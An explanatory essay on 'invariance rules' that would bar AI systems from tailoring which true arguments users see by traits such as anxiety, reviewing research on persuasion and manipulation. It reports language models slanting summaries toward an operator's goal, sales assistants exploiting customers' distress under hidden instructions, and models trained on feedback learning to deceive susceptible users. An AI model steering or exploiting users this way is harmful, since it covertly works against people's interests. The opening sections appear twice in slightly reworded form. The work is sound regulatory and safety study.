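# Rules requiring that the arguments an AI system shows not depend on who the user is

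## How choosing among true arguments can steer people, and what an invariance rule forbids

An invariance rule requires an automated system to show users the same mix of arguments regardless of a specified attribute, such as age, political leaning or an anxious temperament. It can apply to any system that picks content for each person, such as a chat assistant advising customers, a social media feed or an advertising system. Other rules determine whether an argument is fit to show to anyone. An invariance rule governs only who sees which of the fit arguments, and how often.

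The case for an invariance rule starts from the fact that an AI system can steer its users without telling them anything false. Most decisions people seek advice on have true considerations on both sides, usually more than fit in one reply, so the adviser has to choose among them. Selective presentation means making that choice in order to lead the listener to a particular conclusion. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. If the speaker tells only nervous flyers about the crashes and talks to everyone else about ticket prices, everything said is still true, but the speaker is choosing arguments to suit each listener's weak point.

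### Why checking each message is not enough

"Say nothing false" is a per-output rule, meaning an inspector can check it on one message alone. Such rules are convenient because a company can check each reply before sending it, but they miss selective presentation entirely, since a true sentence stays true no matter why the system picked it. Enforcing truthfulness more strictly may not help either. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that training models to give true outputs can backfire by rewarding subtler deception that is harder to detect.

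There is decent evidence that language models (the systems behind chat assistants) slant true material when given a goal that slanting would serve. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) presents 160 scenarios in which an institution advises a person on a decision. Each scenario came with six facts, all stipulated to be true, three favouring the institution's aim and three weighing against it. Every model summarised the same six facts twice, once under a neutral instruction and once under an objective such as raising enrolment.

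The models rarely left out adverse facts. The objective did not change the balance of favourable and adverse facts in GPT-5.4's summaries, and it shifted the balance only slightly for the other eleven configurations. It mainly changed order and wording. When a favourable fact and an adverse one both appeared in the neutral summary and in the one written with the objective, the objective raised the rate at which the favourable fact came first by about 6 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 17 for DeepSeek v4 in its "thinking" mode. The objective also tilted the wording in every model, where a tilt is something like calling a maximum cost of 8,900 dollars "just" 8,900 dollars. An inspector could verify every claim in one of these summaries against the list of facts, but the slant shows up when the summary is compared with the neutral one.

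*JANUS* keeps the recipient fixed and varies the institution's aim. An invariance rule concerns the reverse case, in which the aim is fixed and the recipient varies. In both cases, someone has to compare two outputs to find evidence of steering.

### The insurer's assistant

In an invented example, customers ask an insurer's chat assistant whether to buy extended home cover. The assistant can lead with either of two true arguments. The "risk" argument is that one burst pipe can cost more than years of premiums, and the "cost" argument is that most buyers pay more than they claim back.

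The system infers from how 100 customers write that 50 are anxious and 50 are calm. Of the anxious customers, 30 live in old houses and 20 in new ones. Of the calm customers, 10 live in old houses and 40 in new ones. The risk argument is relevant to customers in old houses because their pipes are old, and the cost argument is relevant to everyone else.

Suppose the assistant could follow one of two policies. Under policy T, which depends only on the customer's temperament, it leads with risk for 90% of anxious customers and 50% of calm ones. Under policy H, which depends only on the age of the house, it leads with risk for 90% of people in old houses and 40% of people in new ones.

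| Customer | Number in 100 | Led with risk under T | Led with risk under H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious, old house | 30 | 90% | 90% |
| Anxious, new house | 20 | 90% | 40% |
| Calm, old house | 10 | 50% | 90% |
| Calm, new house | 40 | 50% | 40% |

In the first row, an anxious customer in an old house has the same chance of hearing about burst pipes under either policy. Even if she asked the same question a thousand times, she couldn't tell whether the assistant was responding to the age of her house or to her anxiety. A calm customer in an old house reveals which policy is in use, because the assistant leads with risk for him 50% of the time under T and 90% of the time under H.

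Reading more messages doesn't fix this if the auditor can't see who received them. Suppose an auditor gets the complete archive of replies with the customers' details removed. Under T, 70 of every 100 replies lead with risk, and under H, 60 do. Neither total is suspicious or shows who received which reply. The fault in policy T is in how its probabilities vary with temperament, which is a property of the policy and not of any single message.

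### The rule in symbols

A little notation helps from here on. Write $r$ for the request, $x$ for the permitted features of the user (the ones the system may legitimately respond to), $a$ for the attribute that the rule names, and $m$ for the message. The selection policy is the set of probabilities

$$\pi(m \mid r, x, a),$$

that is, the probability that the system shows message $m$ given the request, the permitted features and the attribute. In its plainest form, an invariance rule requires that

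$$\pi(m \mid r, x, a) = \pi(m \mid r, x, a')$$

for every message $m$ and every pair of values $a$ and $a'$. In the insurer's case $r$ is the question about extended cover, $x$ is the age of the house and $a$ is anxious or calm. Policy T breaks the rule, since $\pi(\text{risk} \mid r, \text{old}, \text{anxious})$ is 0.9 while $\pi(\text{risk} \mid r, \text{old}, \text{calm})$ is 0.5. Policy H satisfies it: both numbers are 0.9 for old houses, and both are 0.4 for new ones.

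The rule is about probabilities because these systems are random. Under policy H, two identical customers in old houses will still get different opening arguments 18% of the time (twice 0.9 times 0.1). So if one anxious customer heard about pipes and one calm customer heard about premiums, that doesn't show that the rule was broken. A checker has to compare how often anxious and calm customers get each argument.

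Someone also has to decide how much detail $m$ should record. If it records only which facts appear in the reply, the rule would allow most of the slanting that Giannouris and colleagues found, because the models kept the facts and changed their order. This is why $m$ in the example records the leading argument. A stricter version would also record the wording.

The choice of $x$ matters at least as much. Policy H ignores temperament, but it leads with risk for 70% of anxious customers and only 50% of calm ones, because a larger share of the anxious customers live in old houses. If house age is a legitimate reason to lead with risk, that gap is harmless. A critic who thinks both groups should hear about risk at the same rate will say that H fails too, and the competing formal definitions of invariance differ on such cases.

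Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, formulate the rule for regulators as a "counterfactual regulation". Under it, the filtering algorithm should behave similarly on both inputs in every pair on a list that the regulator draws up. One example pairs users who differ only in sexual orientation and requires similar advertisements for both. Another pairs left-leaning and right-leaning users and requires similar medical articles about Covid-19. The users can be hypothetical, so an auditor can test the system by feeding it inputs and collecting the outputs.

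### What a single reply can still reveal

A single conversation is sometimes enough to show that an assistant is steering the user. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models as company chat assistants across 12 domains, including insurance. In one case, a customer who is very short of money asks an airline's assistant whether to take a 150-dollar voucher or a 420-dollar refund. With no sales goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. With a hidden instruction to promote the voucher, it wrote "Considering how tight things are right now, I'd strongly suggest" the voucher. Being short of money is a reason to take the refund, so a reader can see the problem without a second conversation to compare.

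Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to spot replies that pressure customers by using what they disclosed. Given only the reply, the detectors were right 79% of the time on test sets where guessing would score 50%. The best general-purpose model without that training averaged 62%. The detectors are useful for screening, but they look for a sentence that turns the disclosure into pressure. The insurer's assistant under policy T never needs to write such a sentence, because it only has to open with burst pipes.

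When the same researchers wanted to know whether models *target* vulnerable people, they compared. They sent each model matched messages that differed in one sentence, for instance "I feel very anxious about this and cannot think straight" against a sentence professing calm. They then took the rise in exploitative replies that the sales goal caused among anxious customers and subtracted the rise it caused among calm ones. Across the nine open models, with the goal stated plainly in the instructions, the difference was 6.7 percentage points for distress and 10.4 for financial strain. For customers who said they didn't understand the product it was *minus* 3.4, so the models exploited professed ignorance less than professed knowledge, which is not what most people would have guessed. (Nor is any of this inevitable: one model, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the operator's goal in at most 2.1% of replies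 however the operator phrased the instruction.)

This is nearly an invariance test, except that someone has to label each reply as exploitative or not. An invariance test on the insurer only requires counting how often each argument came first.

### Why not forbid manipulation itself

Nobody has a good way to tell when a system has broken the more obvious rule, "do not manipulate". Carroll and colleagues found no consensus definition of manipulation and no reliable tools for measuring it. They sort the existing accounts along four axes. *Incentive* is whether changing the person's behaviour or beliefs raises the reward that the system gets in training. *Intent*, as they define it, is whether the system's behaviour makes sense as part of a plan to cause such a change. *Covertness* is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. *Harm* is whether the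 influence leaves the person worse off.

These are hard to apply to the insurer. We would need to know whether the system learned to lead with risk because that sells policies to worriers, or because worriers give higher ratings when someone takes their worry seriously. To tell whether the anxious customer would have been better off without the cover, we would need to know what she would have decided otherwise, and then judge which decision was good for her. The researchers also point out that asking people whether a system influenced them is a poor test of covertness, since people can be wrong about it and may say yes because they were asked. Relying on complaints won't work either, since only 9.5% of participants in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) detected the steering when the model had instructions to conceal it.

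Courts applying consumer law often ask how a "reasonable person" would understand an advertisement. Carroll and colleagues cite legal scholars who point out that this test works less well when a system writes the advertisement for one person at a particular moment.

Researchers can measure manipulation by its effects, but doing so takes many participants. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants in the chat conditions rated their belief on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with the model for at least five turns, rated their belief again, and then made decisions involving real money. The effects differed between public policy, finance and health, and between countries, so a result from one setting may not hold in another. The researchers also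 counted manipulative cues in the model's messages, but the frequency of these cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds. This makes it harder to police manipulation by scanning text for such cues.

Even the labelling is somewhat uncertain. When two people marked the same 300 replies for Jiang and colleagues, they agreed closely on whether a reply pushed the customer towards an option (0.90 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but less closely on whether it exploited what the customer had disclosed (0.69).

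An auditor can find that policy T breaks an invariance rule from the four percentages under T in the table, without a theory of how mentioning a burst pipe affects an anxious customer. The auditor also doesn't have to settle whether the insurer acted deliberately, whether the customer noticed, or whether she regretted the purchase. I think this is most of the rule's appeal. But because the rule ignores effects, it treats good and bad differences alike. It allows an assistant to frighten every customer equally, yet forbids it from explaining things more gently to anxious people if the wording is part of $m$.

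## How choosing among true arguments can steer people, and what an invariance rule forbids

An invariance rule specifies an attribute of the user, such as age, political leaning or an anxious temperament, and requires an automated system to show the same mix of arguments whatever the value of that attribute. It can apply to any system that chooses content person by person, such as a chat assistant advising customers, a social media feed or an advertising system. Other rules determine which arguments are fit to show at all, and an invariance rule governs only who sees which of those arguments and how often.

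The case for such a rule starts from the fact that a system can steer users without saying anything false. Most decisions people seek advice on have true considerations on both sides, usually too many for one reply, so the adviser has to choose among them. Selective presentation means choosing them for their effect on what the listener concludes. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which someone who wants to stop you from flying tells you about real, recent plane crashes. Now suppose the speaker mentions crashes only to nervous flyers and talks to everyone else about ticket prices. The speaker still says only true things, but now chooses them according to each listener's weak point.

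### Why checking each message is not enough

"Say nothing false" is a per-output rule, meaning that an inspector can check it on one message alone. Such rules are convenient because a company can check each reply before sending it. But they miss selective presentation entirely, because a true sentence stays true no matter why the system picked it. Stricter enforcement may not help either. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that training models to give true outputs can backfire by rewarding subtler deception.

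There is decent evidence that language models slant true material when someone gives them a reason to. For *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) wrote 160 scenarios in which an institution advises a person on a decision. Each scenario came with six facts, all stipulated to be true. Three favoured the institution's aim and three weighed against it. Twelve model configurations summarised each set of facts twice, once under a neutral instruction and once under an objective such as raising enrolment.

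The models rarely left out adverse facts. The objective did not change the balance of favourable and adverse facts in GPT-5.4's summaries, and for the other models the shift was zero or tiny. The objective did change order and wording. When a favourable fact and an adverse one appeared in both summaries, the objective raised the rate at which the favourable one came first by about 6 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 17 for DeepSeek v4 in its "thinking" mode. Every model also tilted its wording, for example by calling a maximum cost of 8,900 dollars "just" that much. An inspector who checked one of these summaries against the list of facts could confirm every claim. The slant shows up when the summary is compared with the neutral summary of the same facts.

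*JANUS* keeps the recipient fixed and varies the institution's aim. An invariance rule concerns the reverse case, where the aim is fixed and the recipient varies, but in both cases getting evidence requires comparing two outputs.

### The insurer's assistant

In an invented example, an insurer runs a chat assistant, and customers ask it whether to buy extended home cover. The assistant can lead with either of two true arguments. The "risk" argument is that one burst pipe can cost more than years of premiums. The "cost" argument is that most buyers pay more than they claim back.

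The system infers from the way customers write that half of them are anxious and half are calm. Of the anxious customers, 60% live in old houses, compared with 20% of the calm ones. So out of 100 customers, 30 are anxious with an old house, 20 are anxious with a new one, 10 are calm with an old one, and 40 are calm with a new one. The risk argument is relevant to customers in old houses, because their pipes are old, and the cost argument is relevant to everyone else.

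The assistant could follow either of two policies. Under Policy T, its choice of opening argument depends only on the customer's trait, and it leads with risk for 90% of anxious customers and 50% of calm ones. Bengio and colleagues note that evidence is mixed on how much more persuasive this kind of matching makes an argument, but an insurer might well try it. Under Policy H, the choice depends only on the house, and the assistant leads with risk for 90% of customers in old houses and 40% of those in new ones.

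| Customer | Number in 100 | Chance of hearing risk first, policy T | Chance of hearing risk first, policy H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious, old house | 30 | 90% | 90% |
| Anxious, new house | 20 | 90% | 40% |
| Calm, old house | 10 | 50% | 90% |
| Calm, new house | 40 | 50% | 40% |

In the first row, an anxious customer in an old house has the same chance of hearing about burst pipes under either policy. Even if she saved her conversation or asked the same question a thousand times, she could not tell whether the assistant was responding to her house or to her anxiety. To find out, she would need to compare her results with those of a calm customer in an old house, who hears about risk first 50% of the time under T and 90% under H.

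Reading more messages doesn't fix this if the auditor can't tell who received them. Suppose an auditor has every reply but no customer details. Under T, 70 of every 100 replies lead with risk, and under H, 60 do. Neither total is suspicious or shows who received which reply. The fault in policy T is in how its probabilities vary with customers' temperaments, and no single message shows that.

### The rule in symbols

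A little notation helps from here on. Write $r$ for the request, $x$ for the permitted features of the user (the ones to which the system may legitimately respond), $a$ for the attribute that the rule names, and $m$ for the message. The selection policy is the set of probabilities

$$\pi(m \mid r, x, a),$$

that is, the probability that the system shows message $m$ given the request, the permitted features and the attribute. In its plainest form, an invariance rule requires that

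$$\pi(m \mid r, x, a) = \pi(m \mid r, x, a')$$

for every message $m$ and every pair of values $a$ and $a'$. In the insurer's case $r$ is the question about extended cover, $x$ is the age of the house and $a$ is anxious or calm. Policy T breaks the rule, since $\pi(\text{risk} \mid r, \text{old}, \text{anxious})$ is 0.9 while $\pi(\text{risk} \mid r, \text{old}, \text{calm})$ is 0.5. Policy H satisfies it: both numbers are 0.9 for old houses, and both are 0.4 for new ones.

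The rule is about probabilities because these systems are random. Under policy H, two identical customers in old houses will get different opening arguments 18% of the time (twice 0.9 times 0.1). If one anxious customer hears about pipes and one calm customer hears about premiums, that doesn't prove the system broke the rule, so a checker has to compare how often anxious and calm customers hear each argument.

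Someone also has to decide how much detail $m$ should record. If $m$ records only which facts appear somewhere in the reply, most of the slanting that Giannouris and colleagues found would be allowed, since the models kept the facts but reordered them. The insurer example therefore uses the leading argument as $m$. A stricter version would also include the wording.

The choice of $x$ matters at least as much. Policy H ignores temperament, but it leads with risk for 70% of anxious customers and 50% of calm ones, because more of the anxious customers live in old houses. If house age is a legitimate reason, that gap is harmless. A critic who thinks both groups should hear about risk at the same rate will say that H fails too, and the competing formal definitions of invariance differ on cases like this.

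Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, propose a form of the rule that a regulator could use, which they call a counterfactual regulation. The regulator lists pairs of inputs, and the filtering algorithm should behave similarly on both inputs in each pair. One of their examples pairs users who differ only in sexual orientation and requires similar advertisements for both. Another pairs left-leaning and right-leaning users and requires similar medical articles about Covid-19. The users can be hypothetical, so an auditor can test the algorithm by feeding it inputs and collecting the outputs.

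### What a single reply can still reveal

Exploitation is sometimes obvious from a single conversation. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models as company chat assistants across 12 domains, including insurance. In one case, a customer very short of money asks an airline's assistant whether to take a 150-dollar voucher or a 420-dollar refund. With no sales goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. With a hidden instruction to promote the voucher, it wrote "Considering how tight things are right now, I'd strongly suggest" the voucher.

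Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to spot replies that exploit a customer's disclosure. Working from the reply alone, the detectors were right 79% of the time on test sets where guessing would score 50%. General-purpose models without that training averaged 62% at best. The detectors are useful for screening, but a reply counts as exploitative here only if some sentence uses the disclosure as a reason or as pressure. The insurer's assistant under policy T does not need to write such a sentence, because it can use the disclosure just by choosing to open with burst pipes.

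When the same researchers wanted to know whether models *target* vulnerable people, they compared. They sent each model matched messages that differed in one sentence, for instance "I feel very anxious about this and cannot think straight" against a sentence professing calm. They then took the rise in exploitative replies that the sales goal caused among anxious customers and subtracted the rise it caused among calm ones. Across the nine open models, when the operator's instructions simply stated the goal, the difference was 6.7 percentage points for distress and 10.4 for financial strain. For customers who said they didn't understand the product it was *minus* 3.4, so the models leaned on professed ignorance less than on professed knowledge, which is not what most people would have guessed. (Nor is any of this inevitable: one model, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the operator's goal in at most 2.1%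 of replies however the operator phrased the instruction.)

This is nearly an invariance test, except that someone has to label each reply as exploitative or not. An invariance test on the insurer only requires counting how often each argument came first.

### Why not forbid manipulation itself

Nobody has a good way to tell when a system has broken the more obvious rule, "do not manipulate". Carroll and colleagues found no consensus definition of manipulation and no reliable tools for measuring it. They sort the existing accounts along four axes. *Incentive* is whether changing the person's behaviour or beliefs raises the reward that the system gets in training. They take *intent* to mean that the system's behaviour makes sense as part of a plan to have that effect. *Covertness* is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. *Harm* is whether the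 influence leaves the person worse off.

These criteria are hard to apply to the insurer. The system may have learned to lead with risk because that sells policies to worriers, or because worriers give higher ratings when a reply addresses their worry. Deciding whether the anxious customer would have been better off without the cover requires knowing what she would otherwise have decided, and then judging which decision was good for her. Asking customers whether the system influenced them is a poor test of covertness, since they can be wrong and the question encourages them to say yes. Complaints are not a reliable test either, since only 9.5% of participants in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) detected the steering when the model had instructions to conceal it.

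Courts have a related problem with targeted advertisements. Consumer law often relies on how a "reasonable person" would take an advertisement. Willis, a legal scholar whose work Carroll and colleagues review, argues that this test no longer applies when a company aims an advertisement at one person at a particular time of day.

Manipulation can be measured by its effects, but this requires many participants. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Those who talked with the model rated their belief from 0 to 100, chatted for at least five turns, rated it again, and then chose whether to act on it, first in principle and then with money. The effects differed between public policy, finance and health, and between countries, so a result from one setting may not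 hold in another. The researchers also counted manipulative cues in the model's messages, but how often these appeared did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds, which makes scanning text for such cues a less promising way to police manipulation.

Even the labelling is uncertain. Two people marked the same 300 replies for Jiang and colleagues. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.90 on whether a reply pushed the customer towards an option and 0.69 on whether it exploited what the customer had disclosed.

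An invariance rule avoids most of this. An auditor can find that policy T breaks the rule from the four percentages in the T column of the table, without knowing how mention of a burst pipe affects anxious customers. Nor does the auditor have to settle whether the insurer meant to steer the customer, whether she noticed, or whether she regretted the purchase. But because the rule ignores effects, it can't separate good differences from bad ones. It allows an assistant to frighten customers as long as it frightens them all equally, and it forbids explaining things more gently to anxious people if the wording is part of $m$.

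A rule that allows small gaps also needs some theory of the user's psychology, which exact equality does not. If the tolerance is five points, someone has to argue that five points are harmless. Cen and Shah hold that "similar" should mean similar in its effect on what users decide. The auditor never sees those decisions, so Cen and Shah reason about an imaginary "most gullible user", whose beliefs follow the feed more closely than anyone else's. They require that even this user's decisions not reveal which of the two feeds the system showed. This is still a model of the user, though it assumes much less than a theory of manipulation would.

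### Where the idea comes from

Much of the method comes from algorithmic fairness, the branch of computer science that studies whether automated decisions treat groups of people alike. Researchers developed a good deal of it while studying advertising and news feeds. In *Fair Personalization*, Celis and Vishnoi (2017) first describe how a feed learns. For each type of user, it gives every piece of content a probability of being shown, then raises the probability of whatever those users click on. Over time, nearly all the probability goes to one kind of item, and known Republicans end up seeing only Republican-leaning articles.

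They propose setting a minimum and a maximum probability for each kind of content, the same for every type of user. With two kinds of article and a maximum of 75% for each, at least a quarter of the articles shown to a known Republican still come from the other side. The system may still tailor which articles of each kind it shows. If the minimum equals the maximum, every type of user gets the same share of each kind. Celis and Vishnoi had considered the simpler remedy of hiding the user's type from the system, but objected that this could greatly reduce relevance for both users and platforms.

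Worries about fairness and manipulation lead to the same rule for opposite reasons. The fear with job advertisements, another case in *Fair Personalization*, is that a group never hears of the well-paid jobs, while the fear with the insurer is that a group hears an argument that works on it too well.

The second fear has become more pressing as companies begin to place sponsored content in chat conversations and deploy AI sales agents, a trend that Bengio and colleagues describe. Policy T can also arise without anyone designing it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to treat them differently depending on whether harmful behaviour would win their approval. In one experiment, nothing distinguished the susceptible users at the outset, so the model had to identify them from the conversation.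 It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users. In another, the only difference between the two groups was their favourite colour, red for the susceptible users and blue for the others, and the model learned to base its behaviour on the colour, which a rule naming anxiety, age and political leaning would not have covered.

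## How much tailored arguments persuade

The best available evidence suggests that giving a chatbot personal information about someone makes it only slightly better at changing that person's mind, by about half a point on a 100-point scale. Having the chatbot cite more facts helps much more. But the half-point figure is an average across people discussing politics in a survey, and much of the case for an invariance rule concerns people who differ from the average participant.

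### The largest experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The models had instructions to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The average condition moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

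The researchers tried three ways of personalising. The simplest was to add the participant's starting score, and their written explanation of it, to the model's prompt. Another was fine-tuning, or training the model further on example conversations. About half of the examples included the participant's starting opinion and reasons, plus nine other pieces of personal data such as age, gender, party and trust in AI.

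The most elaborate method used a reward model, a second model that predicts how much a reply will persuade the reader. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one the reward model scored highest. The researchers randomised whether the reward model was given the participant's data. This method comes closest to the kind of selection that an invariance rule governs.

Pooled over all methods and experiments, personalising added 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. The gain was about the same size for each method in each experiment and never exceeded one point. So the effect is probably real, but it is about a twentieth of what the average conversation achieved. Other changes to the system mostly did more:

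| Change to the system | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning open models on persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Personal data, all methods pooled | 0.43 |
| Reward model choosing replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence, against a basic prompt | 2.29 |
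| Reward model choosing replies, open models | 2.32 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.50 |

The 3.50 points come from comparing two versions of one model that differ only in post-training, the training a developer adds after a model has learned from its main body of text. Persuasion training had a smaller effect on commercial models. The reward model added 0.63 points for them, not much more than the 0.43 from personal data.

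Factual claims mattered more than tailoring. Across the different prompts, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of 0.30 points in persuasion, so using everything the models knew about a participant added about as much as one or two more claims. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. But claims also became less accurate as their number grew. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

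For a regulator worried about chatbots swaying voters in general, these numbers make an invariance rule look like a poor buy. It would take away around half a point and leave the other nine. (They also suggest that a campaign would lose little by complying.)

Even a model without personal data could learn about participants by talking to them, over seven turns on average, so the 0.43 points measure what a profile adds to a conversation. An invariance rule that covered inferred attributes would also restrict how the model used what it learned while talking, and the experiment did not isolate the effect of using that information. The same researchers found that conversation beat a fixed 200-word message by 2.94 points for GPT-4o and 3.60 for GPT-4.5. Some of that advantage may come from adapting to the person, but a conversation also lasts longer and has room for more facts.

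### The debate experiment and its correction

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people in the United States debate either GPT-4 or another participant on propositions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the conditions, the opponent also received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4's prompt told it to "astutely use this information" to persuade. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that people agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher than when they debated a human who didn't have them.

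Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after a ten-minute debate. GPT-4 with access to a participant's personal data raised the odds of higher agreement with its side by 81.2%, compared with a human opponent who had no such data. That figure therefore combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a human. GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 21.9% over the same baseline, a difference that was not statistically significant. Human debaters did no better with the data than without it.

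GPT-4's odds ratio was 1.812 with the data and 1.219 without it, a relative gain of about 49%. This difference was reported as significant in the original article (P = 0.04), but in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that this was a calculation error. The corrected gain is 48.7%, with P = 0.07 and a confidence interval from a 2.9% loss to a 127.6% gain. They now write that the comparison cannot establish that personalising helped. Each condition had only 150 debates, too few to distinguish a large benefit from none.

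The original 81.2% figure is easy to misread. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it as the gain over "a persuader operating without personalization data". For that reason, every group that reads a persuasive message in the study gets personalised text, so the study cannot measure what personalising adds.

Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4's debate texts had nearly the same style with and without the personal data, on measures such as tone, length and analytical language. They suspect that the data changed which issues GPT-4 raised. If they are right, someone checking compliance with a rule might find the tailoring by counting which arguments each group heard, but not by comparing style.

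### Why the results differ

An earlier experiment found no benefit from tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, showed each of 8,587 Americans at most one message of about 200 words, which GPT-4 wrote in July 2023. ("Microtargeting" means tailoring political messages to individuals or small groups.) Some participants got a message tailored to between one and nine of their own attributes, from a list of ten that included age, religion, occupation and party. Others got a message tailored to attributes they did not have, or a generic message written to persuade anyone.

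Averaged over four issues, the correctly tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 points, the generic ones by 6.20 and the wrongly tailored ones by 3.12. The difference between the correctly tailored and generic messages was not significant, and using more attributes made no detectable difference. The wrongly tailored messages were about half as persuasive as the generic ones, and on support for NATO they had almost no effect (0.96 points, against 5.62 with the right attributes). So GPT-4 was making some use of the attributes.

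Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best argument for a policy may be the same for everyone. GPT-4 may have misjudged what a group, such as religious women in their fifties, believes. Or it may have judged the group's average views correctly but written to a stereotype, which puts off the many people who don't fit it.

Neither the attributes given to the model nor the use of dialogue instead of a single message explains much of the gap between the debate experiment and this null result. Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 fewer attributes than Hackenburg and Margetts did, and of much the same kind. Dialogue may help a model use information about a person, but Hackenburg and colleagues also used dialogue, with richer data, and the gain from tailoring stayed below a point. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither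 customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

Most of the disagreement disappears when the experiments make the same comparison. In the debate experiment, the estimated difference between the model with personal data and the same model without it has a wide range that includes zero. The 2024 experiment was also too small to detect a half-point effect, since even a 1.37-point gap between tailored and generic messages was not significant. Both results are compatible with a true gain of about half a point.

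Tailoring looks more effective in studies that match messages to personality instead of demographics. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, matched messages written by ChatGPT to people's psychological profiles. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, the matched messages had significantly more influence than unmatched ones. But some measures were participants' own ratings of how persuasive a message was, and people can rate a message highly without changing their minds. Teeny and Matz warned in a letter against treating Hackenburg and Margetts's 2024 null result as conclusive. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), and repeated that their result might be a lower bound on what tailoring can do.

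### Personalised advertisements

Much of the research on advertising doesn't measure how much tailoring adds to persuasion. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), for example, compared advertisements written by a language model with ones written by human experts. In one study, both wrote for people high in openness or neuroticism, two of the "Big Five" personality traits, and the 400 participants preferred the model's version 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie. In another, with 800 participants, the advertisements used general principles such as authority and scarcity instead of tailoring, and participants preferred the model's version 59.1% of the time.

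Both studies compare a model's writing with a person's. They show that a model can write personality-matched advertisements as well as an expert can, and presumably far more cheaply. They don't show that matched advertisements sell more than unmatched ones. The participants also filled in a personality questionnaire, and a real advertiser usually wouldn't have their answers.

If tailored advertisements are more persuasive, the mildest remedy would be to tell people about the tailoring. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, using popup warnings on political advertisements matched to the viewer's personality. In three studies, the warnings did not remove the matched advertisements' advantage. That is a point in favour of a rule on the system itself, because a disclosure requirement relies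 on users to resist the tailored arguments.

### Traits the model works out for itself

In nearly all of these experiments, participants told the researchers about themselves. A deployed assistant mostly has to guess what a user is like, and it may guess things that no questionnaire asks about, such as whether the user is flustered right now.

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, ran one of the few tests of arguments tailored to a person's physical signals. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset and talked with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against opinions they held. In about half of the conversations, the chatbot received measures of the wearer's heart rate and pupil size, and instructions to infer the wearer's state, choose a tone and adapt without mentioning the signals. Participants' opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations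 with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without (26%). On a seven-point scale, the average shift was 0.57 points larger with sensing.

That would be a much bigger effect than anything demographics have produced, but the result needs a lot of caution. The study had 24 participants, and the confidence interval for the shift runs from 0.06 to 1.07. The chatbot without the signals also lacked the instructions to infer and adapt, and those instructions alone might have made the other version more assertive. The chatbot did ask fewer questions with sensing on, when 68% of its replies contained a question mark, against 92% with sensing off. A preliminary test gives some evidence against this explanation. Judges noticed emotional adaptation in 99.6% of comparisons when the chatbot had both the signals and an instruction to use them, and in only 15.1% when it had the instruction alone. But the judges were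 assessing adaptation, not persuasion, and Wei and colleagues did not check whether the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly.

Halfway through, the researchers told participants about the sensing. Participants then rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but there was no clear sign that the sensing affected their opinions less than before. Since the disclosure always came at the midpoint, the lower ratings might also reflect fatigue.

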